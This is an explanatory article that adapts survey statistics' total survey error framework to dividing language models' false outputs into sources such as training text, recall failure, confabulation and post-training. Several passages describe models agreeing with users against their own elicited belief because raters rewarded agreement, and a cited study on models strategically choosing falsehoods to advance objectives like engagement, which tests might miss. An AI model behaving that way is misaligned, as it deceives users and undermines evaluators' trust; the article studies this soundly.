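# Dividing the False Statements of Language Models into Sources of Error

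## What is total survey error, and which facts about language models are needed to apply it?

Total survey error is the difference between a survey's estimate and the true value in the population. Statisticians split this error by the stage of the survey at which each part arises, using a scheme they began building in the 1940s. The scheme distinguishes mistakes in the list of people the survey draws on, in who answers, in what they answer, and in how the survey office handles the answers.

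Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make false statements for more than one reason. The text a model learned from may contain an honest mistake or a lie. The model may lack a fact and make one up. Training may have pushed it toward statements that contradict what it otherwise treats as true. An overall error rate combines these errors without showing how much each source contributes. Survey researchers have faced much the same problem with respondents for decades, and in a few cases they have been able to check each person's answer against the true one.

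### What a margin of error leaves out

*Survey Statistics* (2026), a post in a blog series, uses the example of a poll of 609 people in Tennessee, dated 19 October 2012, about that year's presidential race. If those 609 people were a purely random sample of voters, the standard error of a share near one half would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 609), or about 2 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error would be about 4 points either way. That margin describes how much the result would vary if the pollster repeatedly drew a new sample of 609 people in the same way. It does not account for voters missing from the phone list, people who hang up, or people who say they will vote but don't.

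*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compares 4,221 polls, including the Tennessee poll, with election results. The polls covered 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014, and all were conducted in the last three weeks of the campaign. Their root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 3.5 percentage points. For a poll of 800 people, a pollster would report a margin of error of ±3.5 points, which implies a root mean square error of only about 1.8 points, about half the actual figure.

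The gap was widest for governors and senators. Polls missed by 3.9 points in races for governor, where random sampling alone would give 2.1, and by 3.7 points in Senate races, where it would give 2.0. Presidential polls missed by 2.5 points, against 2.0 from sampling alone. The 95% intervals contained the result for 73% of the Senate polls, 74% of the polls for governor and 88% of the presidential polls. Sampling still accounts for some of the excess, because pollsters weight their respondents to match the population but usually compute the margin of error as if they had not. Correcting this would raise the standard error of some leading polls by 30%, well short of doubling it. Late changes of mind do not explain much either, since polls taken a month before the vote missed by about as much as polls taken a week before.

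### Where the error comes in

*Total Survey Error framework*, a chapter from an online course in survey methods, uses the example of a firm whose ten employees have mean net earnings of 1,475. The surveyor has only an outdated staff list, which still includes Luis and Lina, who have left, and lacks Jonas and Clara, who have just joined. The mean for the people on the list is 1,515. The difference of 40 is coverage error, which arises because the list does not match the population of interest. Interviewing everyone on the list would not remove this error.

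The surveyor then draws eight of the ten names. There are 45 ways to do this, each with its own mean. Sampling error is the difference between the mean of the names drawn and the mean of the whole list. One of the chapter's draws has a mean of 1,506.

Now suppose that Paul and Emma, the two best-paid people in the sample, refuse to take part. The resulting difference between the sample and those who respond is nonresponse error. Lina, who earns 1,000, reports 1,200. Her answer adds measurement error, the difference between the answer on the form and the truth about that person. A clerk then types Noah's 1,200 as 2,100, which is processing error.

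| Stage | What happens | Mean afterwards | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | Ten current employees | 1,475 | |
| Coverage | Outdated staff list | 1,515 | +40 |
| Sampling | Eight names drawn | 1,506 | −9 |
| Nonresponse | Paul and Emma refuse | 1,292 | −215 |
| Measurement | Lina overstates her pay | 1,325 | +33 |
| Processing | Clerk mistypes Noah's pay | 1,475 | +150 |

(Figures rounded.) The final estimate is exactly right, and almost nothing about the survey was.

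Survey offices also weight their samples to correct them, but weighting can add its own error. Five of the chapter's eight sampled employees are women, although women make up half the firm. Reweighting the full sample to equal shares of women and men moves its mean from 1,506 to 1,512, closer to the mean of the outdated list and further from the true mean. Weighting can only balance the people on the list, which omits Jonas and Clara.

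### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Suppose a pollster could run the same survey 1,000 times. *The total survey error framework*, a textbook section on surveys in the digital age, uses this thought experiment to separate two kinds of error. Bias is the difference between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth. Variance is the scatter of the estimates around their own average. Write the error of any one estimate as (estimate − average) + (average − truth), square it, and average over the repetitions. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and this remains:

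mean squared error = bias² + variance

A procedure with no bias and a standard deviation of 5 has a mean squared error of 25. One with a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has a mean squared error of 4 + 9 = 13, so it is the better choice if the goal is estimates close to the true value.

Bias can't be measured from a single survey alone. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues could estimate it for election polls because most races had several polls and every race had a result. They modelled each poll as a draw from a normal distribution. The mean is the true vote share plus a shift common to all polls of that race, and the variance is the textbook p(1 − p)/n plus an extra amount for that race. The shift averaged about 2 percentage points in absolute size. It didn't consistently favour either party, so the average error across all races was near zero and the bias was visible only within individual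 races. A likely cause is that polling firms have similar trouble reaching some groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Averaging ten polls of one race reduces the random error but doesn't reduce this shared bias.

The analyst partly chooses how to divide error between bias and variance. Some polling firms consistently lean one way, which could fairly be called bias, but in this model their leanings are part of the variance.

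### Errors that cancel, and answers that nobody gave

The survey of the ten employees had a net error of zero. Net error is what remains after opposite errors cancel, while gross error counts every error. Adding up the sizes in the table without their signs gives about 447, but this understates the gross error, because the +40 for coverage is what remains after the errors from two people wrongly on the list and two wrongly missing from it partly cancel.

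Errors also offset one another in the 2020 census of the United States. The U.S. Census Bureau, in *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), estimated a net undercount of 0.24%, or 782,000 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also estimated 18.8 million omissions, people whom the census did not count correctly. Duplicates, other mistaken entries and statistically filled-in records offset nearly all of these omissions in the total. The census also undercounted Hispanic residents by 4.99% and overcounted non-Hispanic White residents by 1.64%, errors that partly cancelled in the total.

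Measuring net error requires only a trustworthy total. The Census Bureau calculates one from births, deaths, migration and Medicare enrolment, but as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) points out, that method cannot measure omissions or duplications. To measure those, the Bureau has to match individuals. It runs a separate survey in a sample of blocks and looks for people who appear in both the survey and the census. Suppose the census correctly counted 900 people in a district, the survey counted 800, and 720 appear in both. The survey then caught 80% of the people in the census. If it also caught 80% of everyone, the true population is 800 / 0.8 = 1,000. This assumes that the two counts are independent. If some people avoid both, that assumption fails and the estimate is too low.

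The filled-in census records are an example of imputation, in which the office fills in a missing answer, often with a value taken from other people's responses. An imputed value looks like any other answer unless it is flagged in the file.

Survey respondents sometimes answer questions they have no basis for answering. The political scientist George Bishop asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up, should be repealed. A third of them gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item about a magazine story. Bishop called such answers pseudo-opinions. In later experiments, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick gave different respondents different versions of questions about three fictitious issues. They concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986) that much of the effect came from the pressure to answer, which depended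 on how the interviewer asked and how the survey treated "don't know".

Pseudo-opinions are not random, however. According to *Fictitious issues revisited*, people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to offer one, especially if the interviewer had just asked about that interest. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to do so. Respondents seem to work out what the question probably means and answer on that basis.

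### Forgetting and hiding

Other false answers concern the respondent's own experiences. Someone who received welfare last spring may answer "no" because they forgot or because they would rather not say, and the data contain the same "no" in either case.

Survey researchers have two main ways to measure such errors, reinterviews and record checks. In a reinterview, they ask the same person the question again. If the two interviews are independent and nothing has changed in between, half the average squared difference between the answers estimates the variance of the response error. But a person who forgets or conceals the same thing both times gives the same wrong answer, so simply repeating the question doesn't reveal the error. In a record check, researchers compare each answer with a document that establishes the correct one, which lets them detect stable errors too.

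Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2024), in *What leads to measurement errors?*, ran a record check on three large US household surveys: the American Community Survey, the Current Population Survey and the Survey of Income and Program Participation. They linked households in New York State to the state's 2007 to 2012 payment records for food stamps and cash welfare (which the surveys call public assistance). They excluded imputed answers, so every error came from an answer someone gave.

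| | Current Population Survey | American Community Survey | Survey of Income and Program Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamp recipients who did not report them | 37.3% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Cash welfare recipients who did not report it | 59.0% | 58.7% | 45.8% |

False claims of receipt were rare by comparison, between 0.3% and 1.3% of the households that had received nothing.

Payment records show that an answer is false but not why. To find the reasons, Celhay and colleagues examined which factors were associated with false answers. If people forget, failures to report should become more common as time passes since the last payment, and they did. In the two larger surveys, each extra month raised the rate of these failures by 3.0 to 3.6 percentage points for both programs, with the length of receipt held constant. Some people also remembered the payment but got its date wrong. In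 the American Community Survey, having received food stamps in the year before the period the survey asked about raised the chance of a false "yes" by 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.1%.

To test for concealment, they used the share of households in the same postal area that were on the program as a proxy for shame, reasoning that a common benefit carries less stigma. The results are less consistent. In the Current Population Survey, failures to report were 0.8 percentage points lower where local food stamp use was ten points higher. For cash welfare, the figure was 3.2 points in that survey, though only weakly significant, and 1.3 in the American Community Survey. Food stamps showed no significant effect in the American Community Survey, and the smallest survey gave imprecise estimates of the opposite sign. The best evidence for stigma is that the effect appeared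 only where an interviewer was present. But households are not assigned an interviewer at random, and neighbourhoods differ in ways other than shame.

In these data, then, the evidence for forgetting is considerably stronger than the evidence for hiding. Both findings are about groups, so the regressions can't show whether a particular false "no" was due to forgetting or hiding.

### Meyer and Mittag's decomposition

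Meyer and Mittag (2021), in *An empirical total survey error decomposition using data combination*, used the same linked New York data to divide the total error into generalized coverage error, item nonresponse error and measurement error. Generalized coverage error is the gap between the true total from the payment records and the survey-weighted total of the recorded amounts for households in the survey. It reflects who ended up represented and doesn't depend on anyone's answers. Replacing the recorded amounts with the values in the survey file then changes the weighted total. The change from households that skipped the question is item nonresponse error, because their imputed values differ from the true ones. The change from households that answered is measurement error. The three parts add up to the total error.

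Measurement error was by far the largest source of error. Celhay and colleagues report that it biased mean reports more than three times as much as nonresponse did.

*The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to eighteen income and benefit variables, using more than two decades of the annual Current Population Survey supplement that provides the official US poverty figures. For nearly half of the variables the bias exceeded 40%, and correcting every individual error would have required changes adding up to more than 80% of the true total. The main source of bias was again recipients who did not report what they had received, although survey offices have traditionally worried more about people who do not respond at all.

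They found that underreporting spreads into the imputed values, because the office draws those values from the answers of people who underreported. An error from one stage can therefore also appear in the component assigned to another. They also found that absolute error, which counts misses in both directions, tended to rise over time even where net bias held steady, so net bias alone would not have shown the decline in accuracy.

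Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, observed that the total survey error framework allows researchers to estimate various components of error, but that the study designs required are burdensome and most surveys don't use them.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

Applying total survey error to language models requires only a few facts about how developers build them. Developers start with the training text, a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text, whether or not the text is true. This stage produces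 the base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies, human ratings of its own replies, and automatic scores, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. This stage affects the model's tone, its helpfulness, and when it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. If a rater prefers a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, the rating rewards the model for answering wrongly instead of abstaining.

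The software produces a reply by picking the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Each reply is therefore a single random draw, and the same question can get different answers on different runs. Developers can instead have the software always pick the most probable token, which removes most of the variation between runs but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

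### Truth, accuracy and honesty

An untruthful output is a false statement by a model, whatever the cause. Identifying one requires only the statement and the facts. Telling a mistake from a lie also requires knowing what the model holds true. The usual proxy for this is the model's elicited belief, which is the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally. Accuracy is agreement between the elicited belief and the facts, and honesty is agreement between what the model states and its elicited belief.

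Suppose a model always answers Canberra when asked many times, in plain wording, for the capital of Australia. Its elicited belief is accurate. If a user insists that the capital is Sydney and the model agrees, the output is untruthful and dishonest. A different model that answers Sydney every time, and tells the user so, is inaccurate but honest. If that model agrees with a user who insists on Canberra, its statement is true but dishonest, and a count of false outputs would score it as a success. A model that answers Canberra half the time and Sydney the other half has no elicited belief about the capital, so its answers can't be classed as honest or dishonest.

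In these terms, the household that forgot its food stamps was honest but inaccurate, while the one that hid them was accurate but dishonest. The comparison is imperfect, though, because elicited belief comes from asking the model again, which is a reinterview and not a record check. If training has taught a model to give the same false answer under every neutral wording, the model will appear to believe it.

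## How can a false model output be divided into components?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety," and the claim is false. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Hallucination to Scheming* to show that the same false sentence can have three different origins. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence of a kind common in its training text. It may have mixed or negative trial results available but still agree with what the user seems to believe, because human raters rewarded agreement during post-training. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would help it achieve.

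Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and selected the reply on that basis before anyone calls such a falsehood strategic. The model may instead have learned the sentence from the website of a company that sells the supplement.

Shi and colleagues sort outputs into kinds. Total survey error instead splits one number into parts that add up to it. Doing the same for false outputs requires a list of stages, a score at each stage, and a rule for errors that have two causes at once. These elements have been published under various names, but no published work appears to combine them. The mapping, formula and worked example below are new.

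### Earlier borrowings from survey research

Survey methodologists have already adapted their scheme to other kinds of data. In *Total error in a big data world*, Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon (2020) made a version for large databases and tested it on the floor area of American homes, comparing a government energy survey with three commercial sources, including the property site Zillow. They found the survey scheme hard to apply unchanged because such databases are built, accessed and structured differently from surveys.

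*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) does the same for digital traces, which are the posts, searches and clicks that people leave online. Some of its error sources have no exact counterpart in surveys. A site's design shapes what people write there, as Twitter's character limit did. A researcher who collects searches for "Trump" to measure opinion of the president also picks up searches about Melania Trump and trump cards. These problems carry over to language models, which learn from much the same material.

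The closest existing model is the Total Machine Learning Error model of Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*. It concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new cases. Puts and colleagues treat the training set as a sample, the learned parameters as estimates, and the labels as measurements. They object to calling a training set "ground truth" because annotators sometimes get the labels wrong. They concede other statisticians' objection that the survey components are difficult to translate into machine learning, and add that the components are also difficult to quantify.

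Machine learning researchers have mostly not taken up the idea. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the more theoretical literature rarely considers errors introduced while people design and collect the data. A program that predicts labels also has nothing like post-training, or a user who pushes for a particular answer.

### From survey stages to training stages

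| In a survey | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Coverage: the list omits some people | The training text omits some facts |
| Sampling: the draw misses people on the list | Chance leaves some facts with one mention, or none |
| Nonresponse: a person declines to answer | Abstention: the model declines to answer |
| Measurement: a person forgets or hides the truth | Corpus error or corpus lie: an author is mistaken or lies |
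| Imputation: the office fills in a missing answer | Gap-filling confabulation: the model invents one |
| Processing: a clerk alters an answer | Post-training alters an answer |

Coverage is the easiest component to match. Many developers start from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and filter it for quality. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

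The sampling row is based on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proves that ordinary training leads a base model to make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The intuition is that when many facts appear only once, many similar facts probably don't appear at all. In practice, nobody can separate this error from coverage error, because there is no list of the facts that the text might have contained.

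Measurement error in surveys includes false answers from respondents who forget and from those who hide the truth. The same category can cover both mistakes and lies in the text a model is trained on. An author who misremembers a date produces a corpus error, while a company promoting its supplement may produce a corpus lie. It is hard to tell the two apart or to trace a model's answer to any particular page.

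A survey office can flag the values it imputes, but a language model doesn't flag the answers it invents unless it has been trained to express doubt.

### Why recall failure needs its own place

The four causes usually listed are mistaken authors, lying authors, gaps in the model's knowledge, and training that rewards falsehood. None of them covers a false answer to a question that the training text answers correctly. A language model can give the correct answer for one wording of a question and a different answer for another. Surveys have no close equivalent. Respondents forget, but once an answer is in the survey office's file, the wording of a request does not change what the file returns.

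In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They first gave each model the passage that leads up to the fact in the source article, and had it complete the sentence in one task and answer a question about the fact in another. If most of a model's eight tries at either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model. Then they removed the passage and asked four questions, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk. They counted a fact as known only if the model was mostly right on all four.

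Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% when they had to answer directly and 11 to 12% when they could reason first. Recall failures made up more than 70% of the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Recall failed most often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from little-read articles and 99.5% of facts from popular ones. When answering directly, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

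The two definitions exaggerate the gap between encoded and known facts, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, it would "encode" 99% of the facts and "know" 66% of them (0.9⁴), even with no difference between storing and recalling. This example is extreme, because results for the same fact tend to be correlated. A finding that depends less on the definitions is that reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that reasoning models had missed, but no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

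Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They took questions that 16 open models had got wrong, supplied the first token of the right answer, and let the model produce the rest. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The right token gives away part of the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. But the models also solved most of these questions without the hint when they could reason at length, which is better evidence that they had stored the facts.

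Recall failure, as defined here, is broader than what either group measured. It covers every false answer where the correct fact was in the training text, even if the model never stored it. A false answer about a fact that appears only once therefore counts as a recall failure, although the scarcity of evidence in the text is a large part of the cause.

The distinction can help developers decide what to spend money on. Calderon and colleagues argue that missing knowledge calls for more text or a larger model, while poor recall calls for better post-training or more reasoning before the answer. Groves and Lyberg, in *Total survey error*, similarly saw the lasting value of their scheme as a guide to balancing errors against costs when designing a survey.

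### A score at each stage

Take one question and score the answer to it as 1 if it is false and 0 otherwise, at five points:

- *T*, the answer in the training text
- *B*, the base model's answer
- *N*, the post-trained model's answer to a neutral question
- *D*, the deployed answer, given to a user in an actual conversation
- *S*, the score that an evaluator gives the deployed answer

Then

*S* = *T* + (*B* − *T*) + (*N* − *B*) + (*D* − *N*) + (*S* − *D*)

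This equation holds for any scores because each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once. When we average over many questions, the left side becomes the reported error rate and each bracket becomes the contribution of one stage.

Suppose the training text correctly describes a supplement's trials as disappointing (0), but the base model writes that the supplement works (1). After post-training, the model answers a neutral question by saying that the evidence is weak (0). In deployment, it agrees with a user who is convinced that the supplement works (1), and the evaluator marks the reply as false (1). The starting value and the four changes that follow sum to 0 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 1. The error that reached the user arose in deployment, after post-training had removed the base model's error.

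The neutral answer *N* stands for the model's elicited belief, so the terms up to *N* concern accuracy. *D* − *N* concerns honesty, at least where the deployed answer contradicts the elicited belief. The last term is the evaluator's error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) covers this error, among others, in a framework it names Total Evaluation Error, after total survey error.

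Scoring each case as right or wrong has a precedent in census work. In *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods*, Tam and Holmberg (2026) give each resident a 1 if the census counted them at the correct address and a 0 otherwise. The error is then (1 − *I*) + *I* × *W*, where *I* is 1 if the census counted the person and *W* is 1 if it put them at a wrong address. No one can be both missed and misplaced, so the two terms do not overlap.

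Questions that the training text does not address need similar treatment, because *T* has no value for them. Setting *T* to 0 would mix invented answers with recall failures, and setting it to 1 would attribute the error to a falsehood that the text does not contain. It is better to keep these questions in a separate class and start the sum at the base model. They differ from residents missed by a census in that a model can still work out the right answer from other facts, or abstain, whereas the census is always wrong about someone it missed.

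An abstention scores 0 because it is not a false statement, so a stage can reduce the number of errors without adding any correct answers.

### A thousand questions

The following numbers are invented. A model faces 1,000 factual questions, and the evaluator makes no mistakes.

| Stage | Errors removed | Errors added | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | | 280 |
| After post-training, asked neutrally | 120 | 40 | 200 |
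| In use, with users pressing for an answer | 0 | 40 | 240 |

The first two rows show that post-training cut the error rate from 28% to 20%. These rates don't show that the assistant answers 40 questions falsely that the base model did not, which is a fifth of its 200 false neutral answers. In use, the model gives 240 false answers, 40 fewer than the base model, but 80 of them, a third, come from stages after the base model.

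Finding such errors requires comparing a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for almost 30 combinations of a model and a further round of training. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right, which an average over all questions would have combined. Training models to follow instructions caused low to moderate losses, which were highest in culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics.

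Some of these flips happen by chance. If a model guesses at random on yes/no questions both times, about a quarter of its answers will go from right to wrong with no change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect, and asking each question several times at each stage would also reduce it. Harmon and colleagues add that a lost answer may still be in the model but harder to get out. The comparison also depends on the prompts used for the base model, which may need a few worked examples before it gives answers in a usable form.

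Post-training can add errors in a way that makes two rows of the mapping harder to separate. In one common method, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and training makes the whole text more likely if the final answer is right. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that correctly answers Mount Everest but places it in Arizona in its reasoning. Training then rewards the false location too. They trained six open models on factual questions, turned false claims from the rewarded reasoning into multiple-choice questions, and asked later versions of each model these questions. The models chose the false claim more often, by 4.83 percentage points on average. For similar false claims that had received no reward, the increase was 0.17 points.

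The models retained claims they later retracted about as strongly as the claims they did not retract. They also became less likely to abstain on the same point later. Atmakuru and Goyal note that picking a falsehood from a list is different from volunteering it, so the effect on ordinary answers may be smaller. Still, the models seem to have treated claims they made up as information they had received from elsewhere.

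### Which cause to charge first

Now suppose that researchers could search the training text for each of the 200 false neutral answers.

| What the training text contains | False neutral answers |
|---|---|
| Only the falsehood | 40 |
| Both the falsehood and the truth | 50 |
| Only the truth | 60 |
| Neither | 50 |

The text contains the falsehood for 90 questions and the truth for 110. It contains both for 50 questions, so those errors can be classified as either copied falsehoods or recall failures. If the researchers count copied falsehoods first, they attribute 90 errors to the text and 60 to recall failure. If they count recall failures first, they attribute 110 errors to recall failure and 40 to the text. Either way, they attribute 50 errors to confabulation.

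Banks face this problem when they explain why a forecast has changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual method for forecasts of loan losses. An analyst replaces last year's inputs with this year's one at a time, reruns the forecast after each replacement, and credits each input with the resulting change. These amounts add up to the total change in the forecast, but the amount credited to an input depends on when the analyst replaces it. In an example from *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), whichever of two factors comes first gets all the credit.

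The remedy in both works is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here there are two overlapping causes and so two orders:

text: (90 + 40) / 2 = 65

recall failure: (60 + 110) / 2 = 85

Adding the 50 confabulations gives 200 again. The average treats both causes alike, which is a reasonable convention for a report that needs a single figure, but it doesn't show that the text caused 25 of the 50 disputed errors. From the counts alone, the text's share could be anywhere from 40 to 90, and narrowing that range would take a further study.

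A small experiment suggests that whether a model favors correct statements depends on the kind of falsehood in its training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on text that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. A model that reproduced the frequencies in the text would have assigned the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, this advantage disappeared. The models were small and the problems artificial, but if the result holds for ordinary facts, a myth that everyone repeats in the same form should cause more false output than scattered errors.

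The two tables also overlap. Some of the 40 errors that post-training added could be on the 60 questions where the text contains only the truth. If all 40 were, and the base model had answered those questions correctly, attributing errors to post-training first would leave only 20 recall failures.

The sum over stages does not settle which stage is responsible for an error, even though the way developers train models fixes the order of the stages. The sum assigns the 40 errors made under pressure to deployment. But if post-training rewarded agreement with users, the same pressure might have had little effect on a model trained without that reward. Calling these errors training-induced deception requires comparing the model with one that faced the same pressure but not the same training.

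Averaging over orders would need many such comparisons. With *k* causes there are 2*ᵏ* combinations to run, so four causes need 16, or 14 beyond the starting point and the finished system. A bank can run each combination as another forecast, but any combination that changes a language model's training text means training a new model. Mei and Lin also warn that every combination has to be possible and meaningful. Some combinations here are not, because post-training requires a base model.

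### Where the analogy breaks down

A survey office can calculate a margin of error because it decides whom to approach and with what probability. Training text is closer to what Biemer and Amaya, in *Total Error Frameworks for Found Data*, call found data, which people produced for other purposes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes the coverage of Common Crawl as neither complete nor uniform, and finds no public alternative that supports a probability design. Researchers can estimate how much falsehood a crawl contains by drawing a random sample of its pages, but they cannot treat the crawl itself as a random sample of the world's facts. The coverage and sampling rows of the mapping therefore describe causes of error without providing a way to calculate how much error they produce.

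The survey scheme also concerns population estimates, where one person's overstatement can offset another's understatement. False answers don't offset each other. As Harmon and colleagues put it, knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. In the formula, changes between stages can cancel, but each false answer within a stage adds to the count.

An error count can describe a particular set of answers or the model's general tendency to err. Puts and colleagues revive an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, in which a machine makes bolts and packs them in boxes of 100. Counting the defective bolts in one box is different from estimating how many defective bolts the machine tends to make. The 24% in the worked example describes one set of 1,000 questions. Extending it to the model's answers in general requires an argument that those questions resemble the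 ones people ask.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that post-training moves answers toward whatever earns a reward, while processing error in a survey has no aim. The clerk who mistyped Noah's pay could as easily make the next slip in the other direction. If raters favour agreement, the model's errors will lean toward agreement, however many questions an evaluator adds. In the case that worries Shi and colleagues most, the model selects falsehoods because they advance an objective. Its error rate would then depend on how much a false answer advances that objective, and a test in which false answers don't advance it could miss these errors entirely. One approach Shi and colleagues describe is to compare a model's behaviour under different incentives to deceive.

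## How much falsehood is copied from the training text, and was it a mistake or a lie?

Researchers can look for the source of a false answer if the developer publishes the training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text for its OLMo models, but most companies keep theirs private.

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so researchers split it into single claims and check each one against a reference such as Wikipedia. They then search the training text for each false claim and for the fact that contradicts it, and classify the error by whether they find one, both or neither.

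### Packages, senators and impossible meetings

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, applied this procedure to the errors of several language models. Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts covering nine kinds of task. Automatic checkers split about 150,000 answers from 14 models into claims and verified them. For a selection of the false claims, the researchers searched large collections of training text and sorted the errors into three types:

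- Type A: the text contains the correct fact, and the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the text contains the false claim, or contains a statement that became false when the model took it out of context.
- Type C: the text contains neither.

Type A corresponds to recall failure and Type C to gap-filling confabulation. Type B covers more than corpus error and corpus lie combined, because it includes statements that were true where they first appeared. An error can be both A and B, since a web crawl may contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya.

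In one study of software packages, which are ready-made collections of code that a program can import, models answered programming questions from Stack Overflow. A checker searched the Python Package Index, Python's public package catalogue, for every package the models imported. A name counted as hallucinated if it appeared in neither the index nor Python's own documentation. The researchers then searched for the hallucinated names in training text.

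| Model | Text searched | Hallucinated names found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Only OLMo's row comes from the model's own training text. Meta and OpenAI have not released the text they used, so C4 and OpenWebText, which are public collections of web pages, stand in for it. A name that is missing from C4 may be in other text that Llama learned from, and if a name is in C4, Llama may have learned it from other text or not at all. The counts are also small. With 29 names, the 72% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. This table is therefore not enough to conclude that larger models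 copy more.

In another study, the models had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. No senator matched any of the combinations, so a model that said yes had to name someone falsely. The researchers analysed 500 such cases for OLMo and five Llama models. They classed an error as Type A if the text contained a Wikipedia article giving the senator's real education. They classed it as Type B if the senator's name appeared alongside the wrong college and at least one of ten sampled documents supported the false claim. Many of the Llama models' errors were Type A, because C4 commonly contained the correct education of the senators they named. But with only ten documents sampled, the researchers could have missed false claims in other documents. The question is also difficult because the model must go from a college to a senator, while a Wikipedia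 article goes from a senator to a college.

The third study used pairs of famous people whose lives did not overlap. One prompt asked about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Ravichander and colleagues took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and counted a case as Type B if both names appeared anywhere in the same document. Even by this generous standard, Type B was rare. Type A required the text to give both people's birth and death dates. The text does not have to say that the two never met, so the model has to work that out from the dates, which makes the error hard to call a recall failure.

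How much falsehood is copied therefore depends heavily on what people ask. Hallucinated package names often match something in the training text, but invented meetings rarely do. Some errors have little to do with the training text. When the better models summarised news articles, 83 of 100 false statements came from misreading the article.

### When a match is not the source

Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents for five hallucinated packages per model. Some of the names were local files that worked within the project that used them. Others were classes or functions inside another package, packages no longer in use, or parts of programs in other languages. In these cases the training text contained neither a mistake nor a lie, and the model went wrong by using the name somewhere else.

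Some of the names counted as hallucinated were correct. For two Llama models, they include `rest_framework`, the import name of a popular package that the catalogue lists as `djangorestframework`. A program that imports it will run if the package is installed. In the sum over stages, this error belongs to the evaluator (*S* − *D*), but the search attributes it to the training text. Other names, such as `my_class` and `your_module`, are placeholders that a model could have copied from one of many tutorials or made up itself.

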